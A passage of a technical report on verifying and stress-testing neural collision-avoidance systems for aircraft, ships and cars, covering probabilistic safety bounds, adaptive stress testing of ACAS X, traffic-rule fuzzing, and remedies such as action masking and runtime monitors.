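The objection is also partly right about the encounters. An intruder at 1,100 feet per second is flying at about 650 knots, and US rules generally limit aircraft to 250 knots below 10,000 feet. An ownship at 68 knots would rarely meet such an intruder. Air traffic rules also remove some encounter geometries. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out that aircraft flying in opposite directions are generally at least 1,000 feet apart in altitude, which is why nine of their ten encounters have both aircraft flying in roughly the same direction.

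But the speeds were within the intended range, since Bak and Tran took them from the ranges used to train the networks. The aircraft in the second failure were on headings only 17 degrees apart, so the altitude rule would not normally separate them. In the fourth failure, the intruder was flying at 231 knots and the ownship at 66, both ordinary speeds for aircraft at low altitude. That case shows that the networks can fail in encounters that aren't absurd, though the simulations suggest such failures would be rare.

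### From "whether" to "how likely"

Both methods treat a very unlikely near mid-air collision (NMAC) the same as an almost certain one. Looser assumptions about pilots and intruders make it more likely that some sequence of manoeuvres ends in an NMAC, and one such sequence is enough for a yes-or-no method to report the system as unsafe.

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculate an upper limit on the probability instead. (Sydney Katz, the lead author, is not the Guy Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) They again divide the state space into cells and use ReluVal to find the set *A*(*c*) of advisories that the network could issue in cell *c*. Each advisory *a* can lead to several motions, and motion *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and ends somewhere in a group of cells *C*ᵢ. The limit *P*(*c*) is 1 for an NMAC cell.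 For any other cell it is

$$P(c)=\max_{a\in A(c)}\ \sum_i p_i\,\max_{c'\in C_i}P(c')$$

The calculation therefore assumes the worst possible advisory and, for each motion, the worst cell it could reach. Suppose one advisory leads with 80% probability to cells with a limit of at most 0.01, and with 20% probability to cells with a limit of at most 0.10. The advisory's limit is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028. If the network might also issue an advisory with a limit of 0.05 somewhere in the starting cell, that whole cell gets a limit of 0.05.

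Katz and colleagues applied this to VerticalCAS networks with a much less cooperative pilot, who responds a second late and, in any given second, has a 20% chance of accelerating in the wrong direction. The intruder may also accelerate up or down at an eighth of g. The probability of an NMAC is below 4.73% with 40 seconds' warning and both aircraft initially level. It is below 6.05% from the worst starting cell, where both aircraft are descending fast and the ownship is descending toward the intruder from about 660 feet above. The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

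These limits are for the most dangerous starting positions, so the average risk would be lower. They also depend on the size of the cells. In a simpler version with the intruder's initial vertical rate fixed, the first division into 340,000 cells gave a limit of 100%, which is no guarantee. Dividing the critical regions more finely, for a total of 12 million cells, reduced the limit to 2.68%.

The pilot model assumes that pilots move the wrong way a fifth of the time, which few real pilots would do. But it also makes each second's error independent of the last, so a pilot goes the wrong way for five seconds running only about once in 3,000 times. A real pilot who misheard "climb" as "descend" would keep descending, and the guarantee doesn't cover persistent mistakes like this.

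### Newer tools for whole encounters

Errors that build up from step to step remain the main obstacle for forward reachability. Suppose the possible states include a fast car near the front of a stretch of road and a slow car near the back. A tool that stores only the range of positions and the range of speeds must also allow for a fast car at the back. The next step starts from this larger set and enlarges it again. *Vancomycert* (2026), a paper on a drug-delivery system, says that such errors limit closed-loop verifiers to a fixed time period. VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS were exceptions because their reachable sets stopped changing. Teuber and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the long-run guarantee from a theorem about the motion.

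*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis because each has limits on its own. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) track which starting states lead to which later ones. Their program, CLIPPER, treats the network and the motion over all the time steps as one calculation, then applies the same combination of bound propagation and splitting that α,β-CROWN uses for a single decision.

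CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, including adaptive cruise control and aeroplane control, but no aircraft collision-avoidance system. In eight of the 12, the system meets its requirements, and CLIPPER proved this for six. One proof took 0.7 seconds, compared with more than nine minutes for a closely related earlier tool. The two cases CLIPPER couldn't prove were a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft with only four. None of the five other tools in the comparison could prove them either.

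## What can simulation find, and what can it not show?

The proofs described so far cover the tables or networks at the core of an avoidance system, or simplified versions of them. The complete ACAS Xa is much larger. According to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, the published design of ACAS Xa defines 362 algorithms for tracking other aircraft and choosing advisories, in addition to the lookup tables. A simulator can run all of this software together with models of the sensors, the pilots and the other aircraft. It can estimate how often the system fails and produce examples of failures, but only for the kinds of encounter it generates.

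### Encounters built from radar data

Recorded near mid-air collisions (NMACs) are too few to test a system on, so researchers build encounter models, which generate new encounters with the same statistical patterns as real traffic. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has built several for US airspace. One used 90 days of data from 180 radars, with 5.8 million encounters.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues) describes a Lincoln Laboratory model with two parts. The first, a Bayesian network (a set of linked probability tables), generates the positions and speeds of two aircraft at their closest point. The second gives the probability that each pilot changes the aircraft's vertical rate, turn rate or airspeed from one moment to the next. Random draws from both parts produce a complete encounter.

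Monte Carlo simulation runs many randomly drawn encounters. Researchers simulate the same encounters with and without the avoidance system, then calculate the risk ratio by dividing the probability of an NMAC with the system by the probability without it. In 1.5 million encounters, the risk ratio was 0.008 for TCAS and 0.0028 for a prototype of ACAS X. For every NMAC that occurred with TCAS, about 125 occurred without an avoidance system. For the ACAS X prototype, the figure was about 360.

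Simulation results depend heavily on which encounters are simulated. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports that, compared with TCAS, ACAS Xa reduced the NMAC probability by 17% in a set of 75 million encounters, 20% in a set of 6 million and 54% in a set of 100,000. Such differences may explain why published estimates of ACAS Xa's safety benefit disagree.

### A better risk ratio with more new collisions

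An avoidance system can also cause an NMAC in an encounter that would otherwise have been safe. The risk ratio adds these induced NMACs to the ones that the system fails to prevent. Let *q* be the share of encounters that would end in an NMAC without the system. Let *u* be the share of those that still do with it, and *i* the share of the other encounters in which the system induces one. Then

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{q\,u+(1-q)\,i}{q}$$

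Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, measured *u* and *i* at the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. In encounters where aircraft both turned and changed their vertical rate, *u* was 0.393% for TCAS and 0.343% for a development version of ACAS Xa. The values of *i* were 0.0338% and 0.0485%. Suppose there are a million such encounters, and half would end in an NMAC without any system:

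| | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs not prevented | 1,965 | 1,715 |
| NMACs induced | 169 | 243 |
| Total | 2,134 | 1,958 |
| Risk ratio | 0.0043 | 0.0039 |

ACAS Xa has a better risk ratio than the other system, although it induces 74 more NMACs. Both are far better than having no system, but each breaks the rule "never turn a safe pass into an NMAC" in some encounters.

The ranking also depends on *q*. If only 10% of the encounters would end in an NMAC without a system, the risk ratio is 0.0070 for TCAS and 0.0078 for ACAS Xa. The two ratios are equal when *q* is about 23%. In all of this study's "safe" encounters, the aircraft would have passed within 500 feet vertically and 2,500 feet horizontally. A set with more distant passes would have a lower *q* but also a lower *i*, so these figures can't show which system is better in real airspace.

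### What a million runs without a failure can show

The calculation used earlier for cars entering closures gives a general rule. If *n* independent runs produce no NMAC, the highest NMAC probability *p* compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

In Stroeve's simulations of aircraft flying straight, ACAS Xa had no NMACs in a million runs, so the upper limit on its NMAC rate is three in a million. That limit may be too low, because the runs consisted of 50,000 encounters simulated 20 times each with different sensor errors. If failures cluster in a few encounters, repeating the others adds little information. In the extreme case, the runs count as only 50,000 and the limit is 60 in a million.

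The limit also applies only to the distribution that the simulator sampled, in which both pilots obeyed every advisory. When one pilot ignored every advisory in the same straight encounters, 0.224% of the runs ended in an NMAC, about 750 times the limit.

Only runs that meet a situational rule's condition can test it. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 takes place over high ground. A million encounters would include only about 100 over high ground, and if none of those failed, the failure rate there could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to three in a million would take ten billion encounters, or a million drawn only from those over high ground.

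### Training an opponent

Most of the time in a Monte Carlo simulation goes to encounters that the avoidance system handles easily. Adaptive stress testing replaces the random choices with a reinforcement learner trained to cause a near mid-air collision. The learner controls what the pilots do when they aren't following an advisory. It has no access to the internals of the avoidance system, which the FAA supplied as a compiled program.

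The learner controls the simulation through seeds. A simulator's random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. The learner chooses a seed for each second of the encounter, which determines what the pilots do in that second. It can't read or set the simulator's internal state, but it can return the simulator to an earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there.

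The reward at each step is

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in an NMAC}\\[1ex] -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\[1ex] \log p & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here *R*_E is a fixed bonus and *d* is the smallest distance between the aircraft. The learner can use the penalty *d* to judge which of two safe encounters came nearer to failure. The last line favours likely behaviour, since *p* is the likelihood of the pilots' actions in that step under the encounter model. Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the encounter with the highest total is the most likely one.

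Suppose two encounters both end in an NMAC after three steps. In one, the steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, so their logarithms add up to −6.0. In the other, each step has a probability of 0.1, and the logarithms add up to −6.9. The first encounter scores higher because it is 2.5 times as likely, even though it contains the least likely single step. Without the log-probability term, the search could keep returning absurd cases in which a pilot swerves into the other aircraft at the last moment.

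Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. The tree records the sequences of seeds tried so far, and each round has four steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, the algorithm follows the tree. At each point it either tries a new seed or picks the known one with the best score, plus a bonus for seeds it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point.
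3. It completes the encounter with random seeds.
4. It adds up the rewards and uses the total to update the score of every seed along the path.

There are too many seeds to try them all, so the algorithm limits how many it considers at each point. After *N* visits to a point, it allows about 0.5 × *N*^0.85 seeds, which is 25 after 100 visits. This limit makes it return to promising seeds instead of always trying new ones. After 2,000 rounds, it reports the encounter with the highest total reward.

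### The failures it found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to run 13 of ACAS Xa, the development version in which Jeannin and colleagues found the "do not climb" advisory. They drew 100 starting positions for two aircraft from the encounter model and found an NMAC from 18 of them. Given the same computing time on a laptop, plain Monte Carlo simulation found none at any of the time limits tested. Random simulation similarly missed failures that Bak and Tran found by working backwards.

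The search looks for the worst that can happen from each starting position, so the 18% is not a failure rate. The search also does not prove that the other 82 starting positions are safe.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. In one, the system advised a climb while the ownship was above the intruder, but the ownship was below by the time the pilot began to climb. The system reversed its advice, but because of the pilot's delay the reversal came too late, and an NMAC followed 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time. Most of the failures had several such causes.

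Other cases required unusual flying, such as a pilot manoeuvring hard against the advisory before obeying it. Lee and colleagues considered these cases extremely unlikely. Some are even rarer than the encounter model implies, because the simulator left out traffic alerts, which make a sudden manoeuvre towards another aircraft less likely.

With three aircraft, the search found an NMAC from 25 of 100 starting positions. The most important case involved coordination. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, which exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it normally stays level while they pass above and below. In this encounter all three received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about the problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it. Checking the score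 table alone could not have found it, because the fault lies in the messages between aircraft.

Lipkis, Lee and colleagues have since applied the method to ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. Their paper, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, defines a near mid-air collision for these aircraft as coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. That zone has less than a six-hundredth of the volume of the usual one, so aircraft in random encounters seldom enter it. They replaced the tree search with a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, and report that it performed significantly better. The search needed no hints about where the system might be weak, which matters in independent testing because its purpose is to find problems that the designers didn't foresee.

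### Where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not

In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues look for encounters that TCAS resolves but ACAS X does not. They run two simulators side by side, one with each system. Both receive the same seeds, so the pilots behave identically until the two systems give different advice. The learner gains a reward for an NMAC with ACAS X and loses the same amount for one with TCAS.

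In the 2018 study, Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions with a later version, run 15, and kept the ten best results from each. They then reversed the roles of the two systems:

| | NMACs in 27,000 results | Starting positions that led to one |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

The second column is the better comparison because results from the same starting position tend to be variations on one failure. ACAS X does better in both columns, but the figures are counts of what a search found, so they don't measure how often either system would fail in traffic.

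In one ACAS X failure, two aircraft were closing vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they were moving too fast to do so before they crossed in altitude. It then strengthened its earlier advice, which now brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely. In other cases, TCAS succeeded because it alerted earlier. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

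One TCAS failure resembles the VerticalCAS failure in the previous section. TCAS issued its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer together. It then reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and the NMAC occurred at the third crossing. ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and did not reverse its advisories.

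### Sensor errors and less obedient pilots

These stress tests assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. Official validation studies have made similar simplifications. They usually simulate each encounter once without altimeter errors, then add a random error to the final vertical gap. This method assumes that an altimeter error changes the measured gap but not the advice.

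Stroeve tested that assumption by including sensor errors during the encounter. In one encounter, only one of the two pilots responded to TCAS. In one run, TCAS advised that pilot to level off and then climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically. In another, slightly different sensor errors led it to advise a faster descent, and the gap was 53 feet. Of 20 runs with TCAS, 13 ended in an NMAC, compared with five with ACAS Xa. The combined error of the two altimeters is typically only about 76 feet, so adding it to the 1,380-foot gap afterwards would not have revealed the danger.

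In the encounters with turns or changes in vertical rate, the usual method gave NMAC probabilities 5–7% lower than the full simulation for TCAS, and 9–39% lower for ACAS Xa. The 39% is uncertain because it rests on only 66 NMACs in a million runs. Stroeve suggests that the gap may be larger for ACAS Xa because its designers tuned it using results from the usual method. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it is plausible, since optimising a system can favour behaviour that scores well only because of errors in the simulator used to judge it.

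The pilots mattered much more than the sensors. This table gives the number of NMACs in every 100,000 encounters that would have ended in one without a system. In these encounters the aircraft turned and changed their vertical rate, and the simulation included sensor errors:

| Pilots | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Both obey after the standard delay | 393 | 343 |
| Both obey, with varying delay and strength | 463 | 489 |
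| Each has a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory but may obey later ones | 761 | 947 |
| Each has a 10% chance of ignoring every advisory | 1,950 | 2,110 |
| One obeys and the other never does | 3,330 | 3,980 |

ACAS Xa is better in the first row and worse in all the others. In less complicated encounters it was usually better, even with imperfect pilots. In either case, the difference between the systems is small compared with the difference between the first and last rows.

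This is partly because both pilots sometimes ignore every advisory, and no avoidance logic can prevent an NMAC in those encounters. If each pilot independently has a 10% chance of ignoring every advisory, both do so in 1% of encounters. The real rate of disobedience is uncertain. Stroeve cites a pilot survey that implies about 11%, but also radar data from around 20 large US airports in which pilots followed only 62% of initial climb and descend advisories. If the other 38% of pilots ignored every advisory, both would do so in about 14% of encounters. Some pilots who didn't follow an advisory may have seen the other aircraft and avoided it by eye, so the true risk would be lower.

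The study is limited because every encounter took place at about 12,000 feet, both aircraft had the same system, and the turns and speeds came from uniform distributions instead of radar data. Stroeve draws no final conclusion about which system is safer. There is stronger evidence that pilot behaviour matters more than the choice of system, because the effect of pilot behaviour is large for both systems in every type of encounter.

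Simulation can also reveal failures that an NMAC count misses. In Stroeve's later work, a remotely piloted aircraft follows ACAS Xu guidance to stay well clear of another aircraft flying straight at the same speed. When their paths meet at 45 degrees, the remotely piloted aircraft keeps turning away and back but never gets past the other. The two stay at least 1.4 km apart, so the encounter would count as a success in a risk ratio, although the remotely piloted aircraft can't reach its destination.

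### Searching for broken traffic laws

For cars, a search for collisions can miss most broken rules. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on ten traffic rules. Three older tools, which look for collisions or basic violations, together found violations of only one rule in the time allowed.

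Law-guided search looks directly for violations of traffic rules. *LawBreaker* (2022) wrote Chinese traffic laws in temporal logic and searched for scenes with low robustness, a measure of how far a car is from breaking a rule. It found that Apollo broke 14 laws, and that version 6.0 broke more than version 5.0.

Liu and colleagues' tool, SLaFE, first uses a language model to turn the text of a law into a condition and a forbidden region. For a rule about pedestrians, the condition is that someone is on the crossing, and the region is the crossing itself. The tool then measures how much of the area that the car could reach lies in that region:

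$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{reachable area inside the forbidden region}}{\text{total reachable area}}$$

To raise the score, the tool adds vehicles where the car could legally go and moves traffic that blocks the way to the forbidden region. It also reuses promising scenes for similar rules, so a scene that nearly produced illegal parking by a crossing can help test a rule about parking near a stop sign.

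SLaFE made Apollo 7.0 break all ten rules, taking an average of 5.1 minutes and 5.5 simulations per rule. The best earlier tool made it break nine, at an average of 9.0 minutes per rule. The timing favours SLaFE somewhat, because it counts only the time since the previous rule was broken, and the search for each rule benefits from earlier searching. Without sharing between rules, SLaFE made Apollo break nine rules and took an average of 8.6 minutes per rule.

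In *ROMAN*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) produced violations of all 81 formal rules they tested on Apollo 8.0. They trained a neural network on 12,800 scenes from *LawBreaker* to generate new scenes, giving more weight to violations that a language model rated as severe and common.

The figure of 81 should be interpreted carefully because a car can violate a formula without breaking the law. One Chinese rule permits a right turn at a red light if the car doesn't obstruct anyone. The formula instead requires the car to start moving once the way is clear, so a car that legally waits for green violates it. Another rule says that a car already past the stop line may proceed on yellow. A high count of violated formulas can therefore include cases where the car was harmlessly cautious.

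SLaFE also differs from adaptive stress testing in that its score doesn't account for how likely a scene is. If the tool surrounds a car with traffic until the only free space is a crossing, the resulting violation may be weak evidence of how the car behaves in ordinary driving. A count of broken rules is useful for finding faults to investigate, but it can't be converted into a rate of violations per mile.

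### What the simulator leaves out

Simulation can include the complete software, pilots who disobey advisories, and three aircraft at once, all of which are hard to cover with a proof. But it can't find a failure that depends on something missing from the simulator. The stress tests of ACAS X modeled sensors without noise, so they could not find a near mid-air collision caused by a faulty altitude reading, however long or powerful the search.

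The same problem affects the encounter models. Stroeve notes that developers of ACAS Xu used models based on crewed aircraft because there was too little radar data on drones. A drone that circles over a field or flies back and forth along a power line may meet other aircraft in ways that these models rarely or never generate. His simulations also left out extreme weather and equipment faults, which would need separate models.

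Designers may also miss a wrong assumption, such as a fixed pilot delay, if they test a policy on the same simulator they used to tune it. Stroeve therefore recommends that the final evaluation use different models of encounters, sensors and pilots from those used in design.

Simulations of driving can leave out context that is an ordinary part of the road. Liu and colleagues build their scenes from lanes, intersections, crossings, traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles. They put all vehicles other than the test car in one category, so a police car holding back traffic would be no different from any other stopped car. A search over such scenes might never reproduce what happened to Waymo's cars on the freeway, however long it ran.

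## What can be done when a policy breaks a rule?

If designers know why a policy breaks a rule, they can sometimes repair the cause, for example by adding a missing fact to the state. Four other remedies work even without a diagnosis:

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the policy on counterexamples | Nothing, though violations usually become rarer | The policy may get worse at something else |
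| Restrict its actions | Every action obeys the written rules, if such an action exists | Less freedom to reach the destination |
| Monitor it and switch to a fallback | The vehicle stays safe if the switch comes in time and the fallback works | Unnecessary interventions |
| Narrow the operating conditions | Whatever someone has proved for those conditions | No service, or no protection, outside them |

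### Retraining on counterexamples

Müller and colleagues built the search for counterexamples into the training of a ship's policy. The rule was the COLREGs give-way formula, and each round of training had three steps:

1. The program draws 16 starting situations. For each one, an optimiser tries up to 320 ways of steering the other ship, looking for one that makes the current policy break the rule. The other ship must obey the rules itself, so any violation is the policy's fault.
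2. The resulting scenarios join a pool of 1,024 and replace the oldest ones.
3. The policy trains on scenarios drawn at random from the pool, with a penalty for each violation.

For comparison, they trained a policy with the same learning algorithm on random scenarios, using settings tuned to suit that policy. They repeated each kind of training ten times and tried three different optimisers, which gave similar results:

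| | Random scenarios in training | Counterexamples in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applies | 21% | 33–38% |
| Policy obeys the rule when it applies | 78% | 89–90% |
| Policy breaks the rule, as a share of all scenarios | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
| Ship reaches its destination | 75% | 44–47% |

In random test scenarios, retraining roughly halves the rate of violations when the rule applies. But the retrained policies get into encounters more often, so the share of all scenarios with a violation falls only slightly. The retrained policies also reach the destination much less often.

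On scenarios produced by the search, the retrained policies obeyed the rule 72–73% of the time when it applied, compared with 36% for the ordinary policy. The comparison favours the retrained policies because the scenarios came from their own training pools, yet they still broke the rule in more than a quarter of these encounters.

Müller and colleagues didn't test whether fixing one case broke another, but it can happen because a network uses the same weights in every situation. In a constructed example, a policy turns whenever this score is positive:

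$$D=-0.2\,x_1+0.1\,x_2$$

In case A, both inputs are 1 and the ship should turn, but the score is −0.1, so it doesn't. In case B, *x*₁ is 1, *x*₂ is 0 and the ship should keep its course. The score is −0.2, so it does. Suppose that training on case A raises both weights by 0.3. The score for A becomes 0.5, which is right, but the score for B becomes 0.1, so the ship now turns when it shouldn't. Training on both cases together could have produced weights of −0.1 and 0.3, which give the right action in both cases.

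Designers should therefore keep old counterexamples and test every new version of the policy on all of them. Müller and colleagues' pool keeps scenarios from only the last 64 rounds, so an older failure could return unnoticed. Any proof about the previous network doesn't apply to the retrained one, so a verifier has to check every rule again.

### Restricting the actions

Krasowski and Althoff guarantee compliance by removing actions before the policy chooses, a method called action masking. Their policy has about 50 actions, nearly all of them combinations of a turning rate and an acceleration. The mask depends on the situation:

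| Situation | Actions the policy may choose |
|---|---|
| No encounter | All ordinary actions |
| Ownship must stand on | Keep course and speed |
| Ownship must give way | Turns that begin a verified manoeuvre |
| Emergency | Hand over to the emergency controller |

To verify a turn, the program simulates it for 40 seconds, assuming the other ship keeps its course and speed. The turning ship must change its heading by at least 20 degrees, stay clear of the other ship and end up off the collision course. If 40 seconds isn't enough, the program extends the manoeuvre in 40-second segments, up to 200 seconds.

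They tested three arrangements on 600 constructed encounters, again with ten training runs each:

| Policy | Reached destination | Collided | Violations per voyage | Time under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for obeying the rules, no mask | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Same policy, mask added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| Trained with the mask | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |

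Adding the mask after training nearly halves the success rate, probably because the mask takes the ship into situations that were rare in training. A policy trained with the mask learns to work within it, and its success rate falls by only about four percentage points. On 49 less critical encounters from recorded US traffic, adding the mask after training reduced the success rate only from 84.7% to 82.4%.

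The design rules out violations, but it doesn't rule out collisions, even though none occurred in the tests. All the trained policies faced the same 600 encounters, so the true collision rate could still be about 0.5%. The other ships also followed nearly straight tracks and never reacted to the ownship.

Sometimes no compliant action is left. The other ship may fail to give way, or the program may find no acceptable manoeuvre within 200 seconds. Krasowski and Althoff prove that the manoeuvres their program approves obey the rules, but not that it will always find one. If the danger becomes an emergency, a separate controller takes over and does one of three things:

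- If the other ship is ahead and coming towards the ownship, it turns 90 degrees.
- If the other ship is almost directly behind and a short burst of speed would resolve the emergency, it accelerates.
- Otherwise, it steers for a point behind the other ship's stern.

This controller can accelerate five times as hard as the policy and turn 1.7 times as fast, so the ship has some manoeuvrability in reserve. But the controller is unverified, so the mask's guarantee is weakest in the most dangerous encounters.

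### How early must a monitor switch?

A monitor lets the policy act until a rule is about to be broken, then hands control to a simpler fallback. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that ordinary software can sometimes wait for an error and then stop, but a vehicle can't undo what has already happened. If a car must stay at least a foot from other cars, a monitor that switches only when the gap is one foot acts too late.

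The monitor therefore needs a stricter condition. Let *R* be the set of states from which the fallback can still prevent a violation. Let Next(*s*, *a*) be the set of states the vehicle might be in by the time the fallback could next take over, if the policy now takes action *a* in state *s*. The monitor allows the action only if

$$\text{Next}(s,a)\subseteq R$$

For example, imagine a driverless car approaching a closed lane at 25 metres per second (56 mph), with a fallback that brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking alone takes 62.5 metres. But the car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during the one second that the monitor needs to check again and hand over, and the measured distance may be wrong by 5 metres. The fallback must therefore take over while the measured distance is still at least

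$$25+1+\frac{27^2}{2\times5}+5\approx104\ \text{m}$$

The first two terms are the distance covered in that second, and the third is the braking distance from the new speed of 27 metres per second. Larger allowances for delay and error make the switch safer, but also make the car brake more often when the policy would have stopped in time.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that a suitable fallback preserves safety if the monitor rejects a bad command before it takes effect. Physical behavior that departs from the model is harder to handle. If the model assumes that an intruder flies straight but the intruder turns, the monitor can detect the mismatch only from later measurements. The theorem for this case guarantees safety if the fallback acts as soon as the mismatch begins, but a real monitor may not detect it that early.

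### A flight test with a backup planner

In 2022, Cofer and colleagues reported a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with runtime monitoring. Cofer (2023) describes the system in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. It used one aircraft as the ownship and another as the intruder. After an alert, the network and a backup planner each propose a route. The monitoring software predicts the intruder's path and the ownship's path under each plan, then assesses both plans and selects one.

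Because the software compares whole plans, it can reject a bad one before the aircraft starts to turn. It can check plans only as far ahead as its predictions extend, so the demonstrations included replanning to extend that horizon. They also included a moving area of bad weather and a deliberately defective network. The defective network is a particularly useful test because a good network might almost never trigger the switch.

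Cofer gives no miss distances or switching rates, so the demonstrations are evidence that the design works in chosen cases, but they don't measure how much it reduces risk. There is clearer evidence that a backup is needed, because Cofer's group checked a Boeing collision-avoidance network with a verifier and found that it didn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

The software checks both plans against the same prediction of the intruder's path. If the intruder turns unexpectedly, the software may approve a dangerous plan from either planner.

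### A table behind the network

For ACAS Xu, the fallback can be part of the table that the network replaces. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) divides the possible situations into boxes with the table's grid points at the corners. A verifier finds every advisory that the network could issue in each box. The network passes in a box if the table gives each of those advisories for at least one point of the box.

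The system stores a list of the boxes that fail, along with the matching part of the table. In flight, it uses the table in those boxes and the network everywhere else. The system can make this switch without predicting anything, because it replaces the network's advisory with the table's before the pilot receives one.

Covering every input would require about 37 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues therefore fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only aircraft with no vertical separation. That left 304,000 boxes, and the slower part of the verification still took two to three days per network.

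The public prototype network failed in about 40,000 boxes, or 13% of the total. This estimate comes from the size of the list of failed boxes, which took up 974 kB at 24 bytes per box. Networks that Damour and colleagues trained themselves failed in only about 170 boxes. Careful training thus greatly reduced the number of boxes that needed the fallback, which covered the remaining errors.

They argue that their chosen speeds are usually the worst case. That is doubtful as a general claim about safety, since most of the collisions Bak and Tran found involved a slow ownship and a much faster intruder. The hybrid also retains any bad advice that the table contains.

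### Monitoring ships in waves

A monitor also has to deal with uncertainty about what the other vehicle will do. Dietrich and colleagues tested this in *Staying on Spec* (August 2026) with two model ships in a pool. A conventional controller steered the ownship, a one-metre tugboat, so the study tested the monitor and not a learned policy.

They first measured how waves and other disturbances affected the ships in about 100 trials. They then used simulations to calculate sets of states that the other ship might reach over the next 2.5 seconds. Each set should contain the other ship's actual state at least 95% of the time.

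The monitor calculates robustness for the whole set, which gives a range instead of a single number. Here a positive value means the ships are in an encounter that requires the ownship to turn, so a range from −1.0 to 2.4 means such an encounter is possible but not certain. The ownship turns right as soon as the upper end of the range becomes positive.

They compared this monitor with two others. One used a single predicted path, and the other used the time to closest approach and the other ship's relative position. Adding up the trials in still water and waves gives:

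| Monitor | Encounters | Missed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of possible states | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Single predicted path | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Time to closest approach | 40 | 1 | 1 |

Using the whole set was probably better than using one path, especially in head-on encounters with waves, where the single-path monitor had three of its five collisions. The difference between no collisions and one is too small to draw a conclusion from, because even with no collisions in 40 encounters, the true collision rate could be as high as 7%.

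The guarantee assumes that conditions in operation match those in the original measurements. In two of 60 trials with waves, the disturbances fell outside the measured range, even though the researchers used the same pool as for the measurements. A ship at sea would meet much more varied conditions. The monitor also assumes the ownship will keep its course and speed, which suits this controller better than a learned policy that might turn at any moment.

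### Keeping to the proved conditions

The remaining remedy is to use the policy only where someone has proved it safe. Pagetti (2023) defines the operating domain of an ACAS Xu hybrid as preset ranges for its inputs. Such ranges are easy to check, but they may exclude most situations where people need the system. Bak and Tran's proof for the rounded ACAS Xu networks, for instance, covers only ownship speeds above airliner cruising speeds.

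A vehicle also can't always stay within the limits. Krasowski and Althoff assume that only two ships are present, but a third can arrive at any time. The operator therefore needs a monitor that detects when the conditions no longer hold, and a safe response for when that happens. A driverless car can often respond by pulling over, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and needs a different response.

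Switching off a collision-avoidance system can itself be dangerous. Before the midair collision over the Potomac, the airliner's crew received no avoidance instruction because the system suppresses them at low altitude. Restricting the conditions in which a system operates works better for a vehicle that can avoid the excluded conditions, as Waymo's cars can avoid freeways.

### A sandbank that no rule mentions

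In the earlier example, a ship has to give way by turning right towards a sandbank. Suppose nobody has written a rule about shallow water and the training simulator contains no shallow water.

Retraining on counterexamples doesn't keep the ship from running aground, because running aground doesn't break the give-way rule and never happens in the simulator. It could even make matters worse, since Müller and colleagues found that their retrained policy made larger evasive manoeuvres, which could take the ship further onto a sandbank.

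Action masking is even more dangerous, because a hard restriction can force a mistake that the policy would otherwise have avoided. Even if the policy had learned elsewhere to avoid shallow water, the mask would leave it only right turns.

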